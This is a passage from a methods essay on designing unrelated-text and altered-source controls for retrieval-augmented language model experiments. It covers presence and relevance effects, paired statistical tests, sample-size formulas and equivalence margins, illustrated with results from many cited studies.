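- The irrelevant block belonged to another question, under a derangement.
- The "fluent noise" block consisted of sections drawn at random from the knowledge base, leaving out the question's main concepts and those directly linked to them, and cut to the length of the true block. Despite the name, these were real entries with real facts in them.

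| Block | Gain over no block (95% interval) | True block's advantage over it (95% interval) | Share of the question's key terms in the block | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | +0.81 (0.44 to 1.21) | – | 0.86 | 1,113 |
| Shuffled | +0.75 (0.37 to 1.15) | +0.02 (−0.21 to 0.25) | 0.86 | 1,112 |
| Masked | +0.75 (0.32 to 1.21) | 0.00 (−0.23 to 0.23) | 0.18 | 1,116 |
| Irrelevant | +0.63 (0.38 to 0.92) | +0.15 (−0.13 to 0.45) | 0.29 | 1,240 |
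| Fluent noise | +0.60 (0.23 to 0.96) | +0.17 (−0.08 to 0.45) | 0.17 | 1,075 |

All five blocks beat having no block, even after correction for multiple comparisons, but the true block did not reliably beat any of the other four. The true block's gain over no block was 0.81. With the irrelevant block as the control, the presence effect is 0.63 and the relevance effect is 0.15. (They don't add up to exactly 0.81 because each comparison uses only the questions with scores in both arms.) A block meant for a different question therefore produced more than three quarters of the gain that comparing only the true block with no block would have credited to retrieval.

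O'Hare concludes that any well-formed block from the knowledge base is better than none, and that the experiment doesn't establish whether the specific content matters. Content could still matter, because the interval for the relevance effect reaches almost half a point. The true and irrelevant blocks also tied on 33 of 53 questions, so the estimate depends on the other 20. On the specialist questions, the true block beat both the irrelevant block and the fluent noise by 0.61, while on the thinly covered ones it did slightly worse than either. Neither result was significant after correction, but the pattern is what one would expect if retrieval helped only where the knowledge base contained something useful.

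The irrelevant block may have helped because it still contained some of the right terms. On average, it contained 29% of a question's key terms, and it contained none of them for only 13 of 56 questions. It may also have helped because the reference answers came from the same knowledge base as the blocks. A block on the wrong topic could still show the model what kind of definition or relationship the reference answers were likely to contain, and GPT-4.1 might then give the model's answers higher scores. A block of similar length from an outside encyclopedia would help test this, but every block in the experiment came from the one knowledge base.

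The gains over no block are also less certain than the comparisons between blocks. The answers written without a block came from an earlier run with a tighter limit on output length, and no person checked GPT-4.1's scores. In an earlier version of the experiment, with four of the blocks, the limit was so tight that the model often used it all on reasoning and returned nothing. This happened for 43% of questions with the true block and 50% with the irrelevant one. The remaining questions may have been the easier ones, which is a reason to report how many answers are lost with each control text.

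Control text can also change behaviour that the main score doesn't measure. Liu (2026), in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, replaced a model's notes about its task with irrelevant content. The model looked things up 57% more often, but the share of tasks it completed did not change significantly.

### Matching the control to the source

Length is the easiest feature to match, but researchers can still get it wrong. Mahadi and colleagues planned an irrelevant control as long as the retrieved law, but their first version was only about a quarter of that length, so the shorter prompt could have explained any difference in results. They rebuilt the control to a median of 2,000 characters, compared with 2,002 for the retrieved sections.

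Format is harder to match. Serval compared an irrelevant block with a helpful one that listed the record codes the model had already seen. The model lost count more than twice as often with the helpful list, even though the irrelevant block was longer. Relevant text may be more disruptive, but the irrelevant block also contained prose, while the helpful one was a bare list. Serval then tested irrelevant content in exactly the same list format. The result was inconclusive and gave no evidence that relevance explained the difference.

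*Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* has a better-matched control, the placebo made of other documents' headings. The researchers swapped only headings of the same depth, so a passage under a three-level heading received another three-level heading, though sometimes a longer or shorter one. They scored how well the search ranked the evidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The real headings scored higher than the placebo by 0.010 on Wikipedia articles and 0.016 on scientific papers, differences that are small but statistically reliable. The placebo scored the same as no headings on Wikipedia (0.403) and lower than no headings on the papers (0.109 against 0.117). The study measured only the search, so we don't know whether answers would have improved.

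The control should also go in the same position as the text it replaces. Where the source is one of several passages, its position can reveal which one it is. For part of their training data, Mahadi and colleagues asked for questions with five sections of law each, with the deciding section equally likely to be in any position. It came second in 50.4% of the questions and last in 5.1%. This did no harm in their study, because the models saw only the deciding section during training. But in a test set, a model could do well by favouring the second passage, and a control that put a different text there would seem to show that the content mattered.

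Vocabulary and apparent authority are the hardest properties to match. A passage may influence a model more if a manual's name appears above it. The depression, anxiety and "schizophrenia" lists in Song and colleagues' appendix all have "DSM-5 diagnostic criteria" in their titles, while the unrelated list's title has "Diagnostic features of vocal nodules". If GPT-4o's prompts included those titles, the unrelated list had less apparent authority as well as the wrong subject.

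The instructions around the source also give it authority. The prompt in O'Hare's working system instructs the model to treat the block as "ground truth" for definitions and relationships but to ignore it where it isn't relevant. The five test arms left this instruction out. Mahadi and colleagues told their models to use the supplied law "when it is relevant". A model given such an instruction can ignore unrelated text, so the control arm may produce much the same results as an arm with no source. The depression study's rubric instead encourages the model to use the checklist by tying every band of scores to it. The same unrelated text could therefore do much more harm under some instructions than under others.

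### Why several grades of relevance are better than one

These requirements conflict, so no single control can fully meet them. The text that best matches the DSM-5 depression criteria in vocabulary, format and authority is the DSM-5 entry for another psychiatric disorder, but that entry is a near-miss source, which may share symptoms with depression. The text least related to depression will usually look least like the DSM-5.

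A series of texts can at least show where the score changes. Suppose a grader agrees well with experts when it has the depression criteria and badly when it has a list about the throat. If criteria for other psychiatric disorders work almost as well as the depression criteria, the psychiatric style or vocabulary probably explains most of the improvement over the throat list. If they do as badly as the throat list, the grader needs the depression criteria themselves. The depression study included criteria for other psychiatric disorders, and their results fell in between, which comparing only the two extremes would not have shown.

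The series could be better, because the step from vocal nodules to "schizophrenia" changes not only the subject, from the throat to the mind, but also the publisher, the style and the length (from 84 words to 126). The DSM-5 criteria for stuttering would be a useful text to add between the two. They come from the same manual as the depression criteria but concern speech, although they mention anxiety about speaking. If GPT-4o did much better with the stuttering criteria than with the vocal nodules list, the manual's style would be a likely reason. Adding a copy of the depression criteria with one or two replaced would show how sensitive the grader is to small changes.

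Researchers should rank the lists by relevance before they see any scores. Otherwise they may be tempted to assume that the list with the second-highest score was the second most relevant.

### Checking that the text is unrelated

A list can look unrelated and still overlap with the target condition. One line of the vocal nodules list mentions "vocal fatigue", which means a tired voice, but a model that matches words loosely could count it as fatigue, a symptom of depression. Another line mentions the feeling of something stuck in the throat, called globus. Its older name, globus hystericus, reflects a belief that emotional distress caused it. Even if people with depression do have more throat symptoms than others, this would probably have made little difference to GPT-4o, which was grading explanations of Reddit posts. It would matter more in a study that looked for depression in recordings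 of patients' voices.

The anxiety list overlaps much more, sharing three symptoms with depression. A grader could use those symptoms to give sensible scores to an explanation of depression, so anxiety would be a poor choice for the unrelated source, though a reasonable one for a near-miss source.

The most direct check is to have clinicians who don't know the model's scores read every line of the control text and rate how strongly it would support the target diagnosis. They should also confirm that the text matches its title. A psychiatrist would probably have noticed that the "schizophrenia" list describes delusional disorder.

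Word overlap is easy to calculate but can be misleading, as these lists show. Apart from common words such as "or" and "the", the DSM-5 depression list shares seven exact words with the PHQ-9, three with the vocal nodules list ("fatigue", "feeling" and "excessive"), two with the anxiety list ("excessive" and "activities") and one with the schizophrenia list ("markedly"). By this count, vocal nodules are closer to depression than anxiety is. Treating related forms such as "fatigue" and "fatigued" as the same word raises the totals to five for anxiety and four for vocal nodules, a difference of only one word. The count also doesn't capture the connection between "insomnia" in one list and "sleep disturbance" in the other.

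Embeddings can catch such connections. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar numbers. But similarity scores also depend on length. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) examines an apparent difference between right-leaning and left-leaning Reddit users in how alike their comments had become. When the researchers replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length, removing any connection to its topic or author, 81% of the difference remained. A short checklist could therefore seem less similar to the depression criteria than a long one just because it is short. Comparing texts of equal length would reduce the problem.

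When the sources vary from case to case, researchers can search each control text for the answer itself. O'Hare used this kind of search and found that most of the irrelevant blocks contained some of the question's key terms. Mahadi and colleagues chose irrelevant sections that their search methods had not retrieved for the question, but a later check still found an overlap in 11 of 398 cases. They kept those cases in the analysis. Excluding so few cases would probably change little, but researchers can easily report the result both ways.

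Finally, it helps to use several unrelated texts instead of one. The Reddit study drew its random comments fifty times, and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant in 58% of the draws, so a single draw could easily have led to either conclusion. The depression study's figure of 0.172 for unrelated text comes from a single list, for vocal nodules. Testing lists for a sprained ankle, a cataract and a kidney stone, each about as long as the depression criteria and in the same style, would show whether that figure is typical of unrelated text.

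## Measuring what the source contributed

Once researchers have chosen an unrelated text, they can compare three scores: N with no source, U with the unrelated source and R with the relevant source. The presence effect and the relevance effect are the steps between them:

presence effect = U − N

relevance effect = R − U

The two effects add up to the total gain, because U cancels out: (U − N) + (R − U) = R − N. Suppose again that a model classifies 70 of 100 users correctly without the DSM-5 list and 78 with it. If it gets 76 right with an unrelated list, the presence effect is 6 and the relevance effect is 2, so the criteria account for little of the gain. If it gets 69 right with the unrelated list, the effects are −1 and 9, so the criteria account for all of the gain.

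Either effect can be negative, so it is safer to report both than to report what percentage of the gain came from each. In *In RAG We Trust?*, Fasolino (2026) gave factual questions to a small Llama model. The model answered 83.7% correctly with no source, 77.6% with passages retrieved for the question, and none with three true passages on other subjects. The presence effect was therefore −83.7 points and the relevance effect +77.6. The relevance effect alone would make retrieval look essential, but the model scored about six points higher with no source.

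The zero came from the instructions, which told the model to answer only from the passages and otherwise to reply that it lacked information. The model gave that reply in all 147 runs with off-topic passages. That instruction makes no sense without passages, so in the no-source arm Fasolino told the model to answer from its own knowledge. The presence effect here therefore includes the effect of changing the instructions as well as the text.

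### Random entries from a knowledge base

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, measured both effects, which they call priming (presence) and targeting (relevance). Their models read a sentence from a news article or political manifesto and decided which of 19 human values it expressed, such as tradition or personal security. About half of the sentences expressed none. The source came from a knowledge base of 58 short entries: definitions of the values, advice for people labelling sentences, and comparisons between values that are easy to confuse. A search system picked the two entries closest in meaning to its query. For the larger models, the query was the sentence being labelled. For the control, the researchers drew two of the 58 entries at random and changed nothing else.

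They tested Gemma-3-12B, a general-purpose language model, without training it on the task. They also tested DeBERTa, a much smaller encoder (a model that classifies text but doesn't write it), after training it on about 45,000 labelled sentences. The scores are macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. Macro-F1 averages this over the 19 values, so that rare values count as much as common ones.

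| Model and input | No source | Relevant source | Presence effect | Relevance effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, sentence alone | .198 | .219 | +.008 | +.013 |
| Gemma, sentence and its neighbours | .194 | .217 | .000 | +.024 |
| Gemma, full document | .181 | .202 | +.001 | +.020 |
| DeBERTa, full document | .285 | .314 | +.027 | +.003 |

(Some rows are off by .001 because of rounding.)

On full documents the two models gained similar amounts, but for different reasons. Nearly all of Gemma's gain came from having the right entries. The 95% interval for its relevance effect is .013 to .027, while its presence effect is not significantly different from zero (p = .66). About nine tenths of DeBERTa's gain came from having any entries at all, whether or not they were the right ones. Yeste and Rosso propose that DeBERTa learned the system of values from seeing the definitions repeatedly in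 training, while Gemma, which had no such training, needed the right entry for each sentence.

That may be right, but the two models' no-source arms also differed. Gemma's prompt contained a one-line definition of every value in all three arms, while DeBERTa's input without a source had no definitions. Random entries therefore gave DeBERTa new information but mostly repeated what Gemma already had. Testing Gemma without the built-in definitions would show how much of the contrast between the models comes from this difference.

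The random entries weren't strictly unrelated either, since all 58 entries are about the same 19 values. A random entry would match the sentence's correct labels about 19% of the time by chance, compared with 41.3% for retrieved entries. The presence effect in this experiment is therefore the effect of adding any text about these values, and two paragraphs about gardening might help DeBERTa much less.

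Gemma's control needed only a different prompt. DeBERTa, however, had been trained on examples with retrieved entries, so a lower score with random entries at test time might have reflected only the unfamiliar input. Yeste and Rosso therefore trained new copies of DeBERTa with random entries from the start. This comparison is fairer, but it measures whether an encoder needs relevant entries to reach a given score, rather than how much a trained encoder depends on the entries it receives. Swapping in random entries at test time would measure that dependence, which is closer to what a clinic would want to know about a tool it had already bought.

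A retrained control can also show that relevant documents help. Lampinen and colleagues used one on a benchmark that tests whether a model that has learned a relation in one direction can use it in reverse. A model that retrieved relevant documents could do this, but a model trained and tested with irrelevant documents failed to generalize on the key tests.

Retraining adds noise, because two training runs of the same model never end up quite alike. In DeBERTa's three runs, the presence effect was .025, .039 and .015. Subtracting these from the total gains leaves relevance effects of about .005, −.003 and .009, so the larger a run's presence effect, the smaller its relevance effect. This is partly because U is added in one effect and subtracted in the other, so a score that is high by chance in the unrelated arm raises the presence effect and lowers the relevance effect by the same amount.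 The presence effect was statistically significant in every run. The relevance effect was not significant in any run, but it came close in the third (p = .06), so relevant entries may still help DeBERTa a little.

### What each pattern of scores permits

In the table below, "≈" means that two scores are close enough to count as equal, by a standard that the researchers set beforehand.

| Scores | What the researchers may conclude | What remains open |
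|---|---|---|
| N ≈ U ≈ R | The source made no difference to the score | Whether the model ignored the source or already knew what was in it |
| N ≈ U < R | The content of the source helped | Which part of the content |
| N < U ≈ R | Any text of that kind would do | Whether length, format, vocabulary or shared facts caused the gain |
| N < U < R | Content helped, and so did something the two texts share | How the split would change with a different unrelated text |
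| U < N ≈ R | Useful content may be offsetting a cost of added text | Whether relevant text carries that cost, or only off-topic text |
| U < R < N | The source did harm, though less than off-topic text | Whether a shorter source or other instructions would help |
| R < U | The relevant source did worse than off-topic text | Whether the fault lies in the source, the model or the answer key |

Gemma on full documents fits the second row and DeBERTa the third. Fasolino's Llama model fits the sixth.

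The fifth row is easy to miss because an experiment without an unrelated arm would show no gain, and the researchers might conclude that the source was useless. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) reports a result close to the fifth row, using sound instead of text. Models answered 9,129 questions about videos of musical performances. Accuracy rose by 15.1 points when a model that received both the pictures and the soundtrack replaced one that received only the pictures. Most of this gain came from using a different model, since the second model kept 92% of it when Lin silenced the soundtrack. With another video's soundtrack, it kept 69%.

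If silence counts as "no source", the wrong soundtrack lowered the score by about 3.5 points and the right one raised it by about 1.2, so the relevance effect is about 4.7. The three scores fit two explanations equally well. The right soundtrack may have carried 4.7 points' worth of information, most of it offset because processing any sound hurts performance. Or it may have carried only 1.2 points' worth, and the wrong soundtrack misled the model.

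The result in the first row can also occur simply because the text never reached the model. In Lin's first experiments, two sets of results were labelled "with transcript", but a fault in the pipeline had left the transcript out of those prompts. The program now reports how many prompts received text, a count that is easy to record and would be useful in any experiment of this kind.

### Altering the source

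When all three scores are equal, the model may have ignored the source or already known its content, and changing the unrelated text won't show which. A model that learned the criteria for depression in training will apply the same ones whether or not it reads the list. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need a list that differs from what the model learned, such as one that changes the required duration from two weeks to six months. A user who has had the symptoms for a month then meets the criteria the model learned but not those in the prompt, so the model's answer shows which it applied.

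An answer that follows a change to the source shows that the model used the source. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have skipped the altered line, or read it and rejected it as wrong. GPT-4o did the latter as a grader when its reference answer named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy.

Testing the model without a source can establish what it knows, but this takes more than one answer per question, because a model divided between two options will look certain on any single attempt. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 100 answers to each question, using 20 different wordings, and applied a series of statistical tests to classify the model as consistently right, consistently wrong, divided between some of the options, or guessing. This identifies the questions on which a relevant source has room to help, though it doesn't show whether the model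 would use one. If R is no better than U even on those questions, the model probably isn't using the source. The nine models tested were consistently right less often on two medical datasets than on two general ones, so medicine may have more questions on which a source could help.

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, ran an altered-source test with medical evidence. They started from 203 questions about whether an outcome is higher, lower or no different with one treatment than with another. The correct answers came from Cochrane reviews, which are expert summaries of clinical trials, and the source for each question was the reports of the trials themselves. The researchers then replaced the name of the treatment, in both the question and the trial reports, with one of four kinds of substitute:

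- a made-up word, such as "blirbex"
- a real medical treatment that generally didn't suit the condition
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a toxic or illegal substance, such as mustard gas

The edits did not change the trial results, so a model that relies on the evidence should give the same answer as before. The made-up words matter most for measuring grounding, because no model can have learned in training whether "blirbex" lowers blood pressure.

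Nine models took the test, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without the trial reports, they gave the expected answer less often for the substitutes than for the real treatments, and chose "uncertain" more often. With the reports, they answered much as they had for the real treatments. Their answers were therefore grounded in the reports, which a comparison using only well-known drugs could not have established. But the models also relied on reports they should have doubted, accepting the evidence for mustard gas about as readily as the evidence for blirbex. Instructing the models to be skeptical raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points for every model. Given a trial of a SIM card as a treatment, one model reasoned that the term might refer to a flat, possibly absorbable material.

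The experiment never changed the results of the trials, so a model might recognize a well-known trial from its other details and recall how it came out. Reversing the result as well as renaming the treatment would rule this out.

Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, did compare opposite answers, though with existing documents instead of edited ones. Each of their 920 cases has a yes-or-no health question, one document that supports the correct answer and one that supports the wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models:

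| Model | No document | Correct document | Incorrect document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.3 | 28.6 | 26.0 |

Llama-3.1-8B must have been using the documents a good deal, because its accuracy was 32 points lower when they supported the wrong answer than when they supported the correct one. Comparing only "source" with "no source" would suggest that it made no use of them, since correct documents lowered its accuracy by almost eight points. The smallest model's answers hardly depended on which document it had, and most of them were "yes". The two documents in a pair also differ in author, length and style, which may explain some of these differences. Editing one document to support the other answer would make a cleaner comparison, though possibly a less natural one.

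Changes in medical guidelines also provide altered sources. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) describes a design based on such revisions. The model received only the clinical topic in one arm, the topic and the earlier recommendation in another, and the earlier recommendation with evidence from the updated guideline in a third. Researchers don't have to invent false text for this test, but either version may have been in the model's training data, so they would still need to check what it had already learned.

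### The same cases in every arm

Each arm should use the same cases. Some posts are much easier to classify than others, and an arm that happened to get the easy ones would look better for that reason alone. Using the same cases largely cancels these differences. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) looked at 40 comparisons between language models on public benchmarks. The median comparison needed less than half as many questions when the analysis paired the two models' answers by question as when it treated them as separate samples.

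For answers that are simply right or wrong, the usual choice is McNemar's test. It ignores every case that is right in both arms or wrong in both, and looks only at those that change. If the arms are equally good, a changed case is as likely to have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right, like a coin toss. Fasolino's first version of the experiment, which tested what happens when someone corrupts the retrieved passages, gives an example. Two arms were supposed to contain the same uncorrupted text, yet 15 of 147 runs changed in correctness between them, 14 of them for the worse. The chance of a fair coin landing at least that unevenly is

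p = 2 × (1 + 15) / 2¹⁵ ≈ 0.001

where 1 + 15 counts the ways to get no heads or one head in 15 tosses, and the 2 allows for an imbalance in either direction. A reviewer thought the split too uneven for chance and asked for an explanation. It turned out that a programming error had put a corrupted passage into one of the two arms. After Fasolino fixed it, only one run in 147 changed.

*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out that the test needs at least six changed cases to reach significance at the 5% level, even if every change is in the same direction (six out of six has a probability of 0.03, and five out of five has 0.06). So in an experiment with 60 cases, no difference below 10 points can be significant. The coin-toss version is also rather conservative. According to *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, the large-sample approximation and a variant called mid-p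 have considerably more power to detect a real difference.

Macro-F1 has no value for a single case, so McNemar's test doesn't suit it, and Yeste and Rosso used a paired bootstrap instead. This method draws cases at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, scores both arms on the drawn cases, and records the difference. After many such draws, the middle 95% of the differences give the interval. The method also works for correlations, such as those between GPT-4o's grades and the experts' ratings, where it is an alternative to Williams's test.

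Resampling should keep related cases together. Twelve of Fasolino's 49 questions were repeats, so the intervals for the corrected experiment came from resampling the 37 distinct ones. Yeste and Rosso resampled 14,569 single sentences, although these came from only 522 documents and sentences from the same document share much of their input. Their intervals are probably a little too narrow, but this is unlikely to matter for Gemma's relevance effect on full documents, which is far from zero. In one of Kotawala's analyses, four of nine gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard were too small for the benchmark to resolve reliably. That number rose to six when the analysis allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject.

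### Changed answers

Researchers should report how many answers went from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, because these changes cancel out in the overall difference in accuracy. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) describes two methods of compressing a model that gave scores only 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics problems. But 9.1% of the answers were right under the first method and wrong under the second, and 8.5% were the reverse. Singh also surveyed published results and found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. In 128 of them, the two models got different questions right.

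These counts help researchers interpret equal scores across all arms. If the relevant and unrelated sources produce nearly identical answers case by case, the model is probably ignoring both or answering from memory. If a fifth of the answers change but the gains and losses cancel, the text is clearly influencing the model, and the researchers can look at which cases it helps.

Adding retrieved entries to DeBERTa's input changed the labels it predicted for 46.5% of the sentences. Of those, 23% became exactly correct, 20% stopped being exactly correct, and the rest were wrong both times. The gain of about .03 in macro-F1 therefore came from many changes that only slightly favoured the right answer. For two sentences from the same document, an entry about the security of society corrected the first sentence's label and added a wrong label to the second.

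Many models choose their words partly at random, so some answers change even when the prompt doesn't. When Fasolino sent identical prompts twice, the wording differed in about 12% of the pairs, though correctness almost never did. Researchers can measure this baseline by running one arm of the experiment twice. Only changes beyond it are evidence that the source had an effect.

### How many cases an experiment needs

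The number of cases depends on the difference the researchers want to detect and on how many cases change between the arms. The usual formula for McNemar's test, published by R. J. Connor in 1987 and set out with code on Zarathu's *mcnemar 2 sided*, is

n = [ 1.96 × √c + 0.84 × √(c − d²) ]² / d²

where *c* is the proportion of cases that change in correctness and *d* is the difference in accuracy. The 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

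Suppose 10% of cases change and the relevant source is 3 percentage points better than the unrelated one. Then 6.5% of cases improve and 3.5% get worse. With c = 0.10 and d = 0.03, the two terms in the bracket are 0.620 and 0.265. Their sum is 0.885, and squaring it and dividing by d² = 0.0009 gives about 870 cases. The conclusion would depend entirely on the roughly 87 cases that change, of which about 57 improve and 30 get worse.

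The table gives the result for other values. The last column uses a different calculation because it is for showing that two arms are equally good to within 3 points.

| Cases that change | To detect 2 points | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points | To show equivalence within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 979 | 434 | 155 | 476 |
| 10% | 1,960 | 870 | 312 | 952 |
| 20% | 3,923 | 1,742 | 626 | 1,904 |

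Researchers can estimate the share of changed cases from a small pilot. An experiment that tests both the presence effect and the relevance effect has two chances of a false positive. Testing each at the 2.5% level to allow for this raises the required sample size from 870 to about 1,054.

Many experiments are much smaller. Lin found that with 200 questions about long videos, a common size for such tests, only differences of at least 8.3 to 10.4 points were reliably detectable. One combination of techniques appeared to add 6.5 points on the first 200 questions but added 1.7 on the full set of 900. In 35.8% of random 200-question samples from the full results, the main comparison favored the opposite side from the full set.

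### Before claiming "no effect"

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two arms are equally good, because a small experiment can miss a real difference. Before claiming that a source's content made no difference, researchers have to choose an equivalence margin, the smallest difference that would matter. They may then claim equivalence if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside the margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the relevant source is better by more than the margin and one to rule out that it is worse by that much.

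On the full set of 900 questions, Lin's method of choosing frames from a video scored 1.2 points higher than taking evenly spaced frames, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 4.1. Lin therefore claims that the two methods are equivalent within 5 points, while noting that a gain of a few points remains possible. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* has two results that do not establish equivalence. The interval for the small advantage of real candidate solutions over off-topic ones ran from −0.018 to 0.118, so the real ones could have been useless or quite helpful. The paper also compares two layouts of the same prompt, with an equivalence margin of 0.05 set in advance. The difference was 0.023, but its interval reached 0.068, so the paper does not claim that the layouts are equivalent.

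Singh gives a formula for the number of cases needed to show equivalence:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × c / m²

where *m* is the margin. With 10% of cases changing and a margin of 3 points, this comes to 687. However, that number gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of succeeding, and both have to succeed. If the arms really are equal, the chance of that is only about 60%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 brings the overall chance up to 80% and the requirement to 952 cases, which is the figure in the table. If the arms differ slightly, the number is higher still.

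Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, since afterwards they can always choose one wide enough to fit. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. For a clinical source, the margin should depend on the consequences of an error. A three-point drop in a screening tool's accuracy means 30 more wrong results for every thousand people, which a clinic may or may not accept as "no effect".

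## When unrelated text lowers, leaves or raises accuracy

Unrelated text can raise or lower a model's accuracy, so the presence effect is not always about zero and researchers need the arm with no source. O'Hare's irrelevant blocks raised a model's scores, while Fasolino's off-topic passages cut a model's accuracy to zero because of the instructions that came with them. Experiments on arithmetic, general knowledge and long documents help explain the difference. The direction of the effect can depend on where the text goes in the prompt and on how many words the model may use to answer.

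Most of these experiments added unrelated text to a prompt that already held everything the model needed. They are stress tests, so they don't measure the presence effect directly, but they compare the same prompt with and without the extra text. This gives some idea of how an unrelated source might affect accuracy in a control.

### One sentence in an arithmetic problem

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 school arithmetic problems and made many versions of each by adding one irrelevant sentence. In one problem, Maria pays $8 for a bar of soap that lasts two months, and the model has to calculate her yearly spending on soap, which is $48. When the researchers added that Maria's neighbour buys shampoo and moisturizer every ten months, the model used the ten months in its calculation and answered $960.

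OpenAI's Codex model, reasoning step by step, solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the versions with an added irrelevant sentence. It solved every tested version of only 6 of the 100 problems. Accuracy was 80.7% when the added sentence was off-topic (somebody's shoe size, for example) and 63.1% when it fitted the problem's story. Telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy to 77.8%, and taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1%.

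The drop may be somewhat inflated. The researchers kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, which raises the score on the original wording, so almost any rewording would lower it a little. Testing a version with a harmless change, such as renaming Maria, would have shown how large this effect was.

### Random documents that seemed to help

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, reported something close to the opposite. They gave models questions from Google searches, together with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, and then added passages drawn at random from the rest of Wikipedia. The random passages went either before the answer passage or between it and the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with eight random passages:

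| Model | Answer passage alone | Random passages first | Random passages next to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 56.4 | 56.1 | 31.1 |
| MPT (7B) | 21.5 | 29.1 | 30.4 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 44.4 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
| Falcon (7B) | 43.3 | 37.0 | 25.4 |

Random text raised MPT's accuracy and lowered Falcon's, wherever it was placed in the prompt. Llama 2's accuracy fell by 25 points or not at all, depending on where the random text went, and with 14 random passages placed first it was about two points higher than with none. In a more realistic test, Llama 2 was given four passages from a search system, which might not contain the answer. Adding ten random passages raised its accuracy from 18.7% to 25.0%. Reddit posts and strings of random words also helped, so information in the added text can't explain the whole benefit.

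Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced these results and then looked at the conditions behind them. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if no passage contained it, and the software cut every answer off after 15 tokens. The researchers relaxed these conditions one at a time. For Llama 3 (8B), with the random passages placed first, the percentages were:

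| Conditions | Answer passage alone | With 14 random passages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt and limit | 14.6 | 67.9 | +53 |
| Prompt put into the model's chat format | 67.5 | 35.2 | −32 |
| Limit also raised to 100 tokens | 77.7 | 80.8 | +3 |
| Instruction also reworded, without "NO-RES" or the five-token rule | 87.0 | 85.1 | −2 |

The model, questions and passages are the same in every row, but the effect changes sign each time. Under the original conditions, Llama 3 mostly printed a row of underscores instead of an answer when the prompt contained only the answer passage. Adding random passages somehow stopped this. In the chat format, the token limit cut off 46% of its wrong answers when it had only the answer passage, and 74% when it also had 14 random passages. Once the researchers had dealt with both problems, the random text made little difference. With the reworded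 instruction, all five models scored 0.2 to 2.6 points lower with 14 random passages than with none. With a different wording, one of the five, Qwen2.5, still gained about two points.

A relevant source could repair a model's output in the same way. If Llama 3 had received a useful guideline instead of random passages, a researcher comparing the result with the first column would have credited the guideline's content with as much as 53 points. An arm with unrelated text guards against that mistake. But researchers can't take the size of the presence effect from someone else's study, even one of the same model, because the answer limit or instruction wording may differ.

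### Random and similar text

Text on a related subject usually does more harm than random text. In Cuconasu and colleagues' experiment, a single random passage placed first lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 56.4% to 48.6%, while a single highly ranked search result that lacked the answer lowered it to 42.8%. The gap was much wider with eight passages, when accuracy was 56.1% with random passages and 37.5% with related ones. This matters when choosing between an unrelated source and a near-miss source, because a near-miss source may lower the score by misleading the model as well as by leaving out what it needs. The relevance effect would then look larger than the benefit of the right text.

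Adding passages also makes a prompt longer, so Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) held the length constant in *More Documents, Same Length*. Each of their 2,417 questions came with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs. Two to four of these contained the necessary facts, and the others covered related subjects. They removed some of the unnecessary paragraphs and kept the length the same by extending the remaining ones with text from the Wikipedia pages they came from. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 generally did worse with more related paragraphs, by up to 10%, while Qwen2 hardly changed. When random Wikipedia paragraphs replaced the related ones, the larger models (27 to 72 billion parameters) did better with more paragraphs.

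That doesn't mean that random paragraphs were better than nothing, because the models did best with just the supporting paragraphs and no padding. A prompt with few documents needs a lot of padding, which comes from pages about the subject of the question. If the researchers padded the random version in the same way, each random paragraph replaced text that was more likely to confuse the model. The models scored close to zero with no documents, so parametric knowledge can't have contributed much.

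Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, ran a similar comparison with whole documents and more recent commercial models. They used 270 questions about long reports, papers and manuals. The model received the document with the answer, either alone or with two or four others. The similar documents shared its topic but not the answer. For the random ones, the researchers used documents they had chosen as similar for *other* questions, so both sets had the same origin and roughly the same length. This is the reassignment method that suits RAG controls, applied to a stress test. The percentages of correct answers were:

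| Model | Alone | 2 random | 2 similar | 4 random | 4 similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 76.7 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
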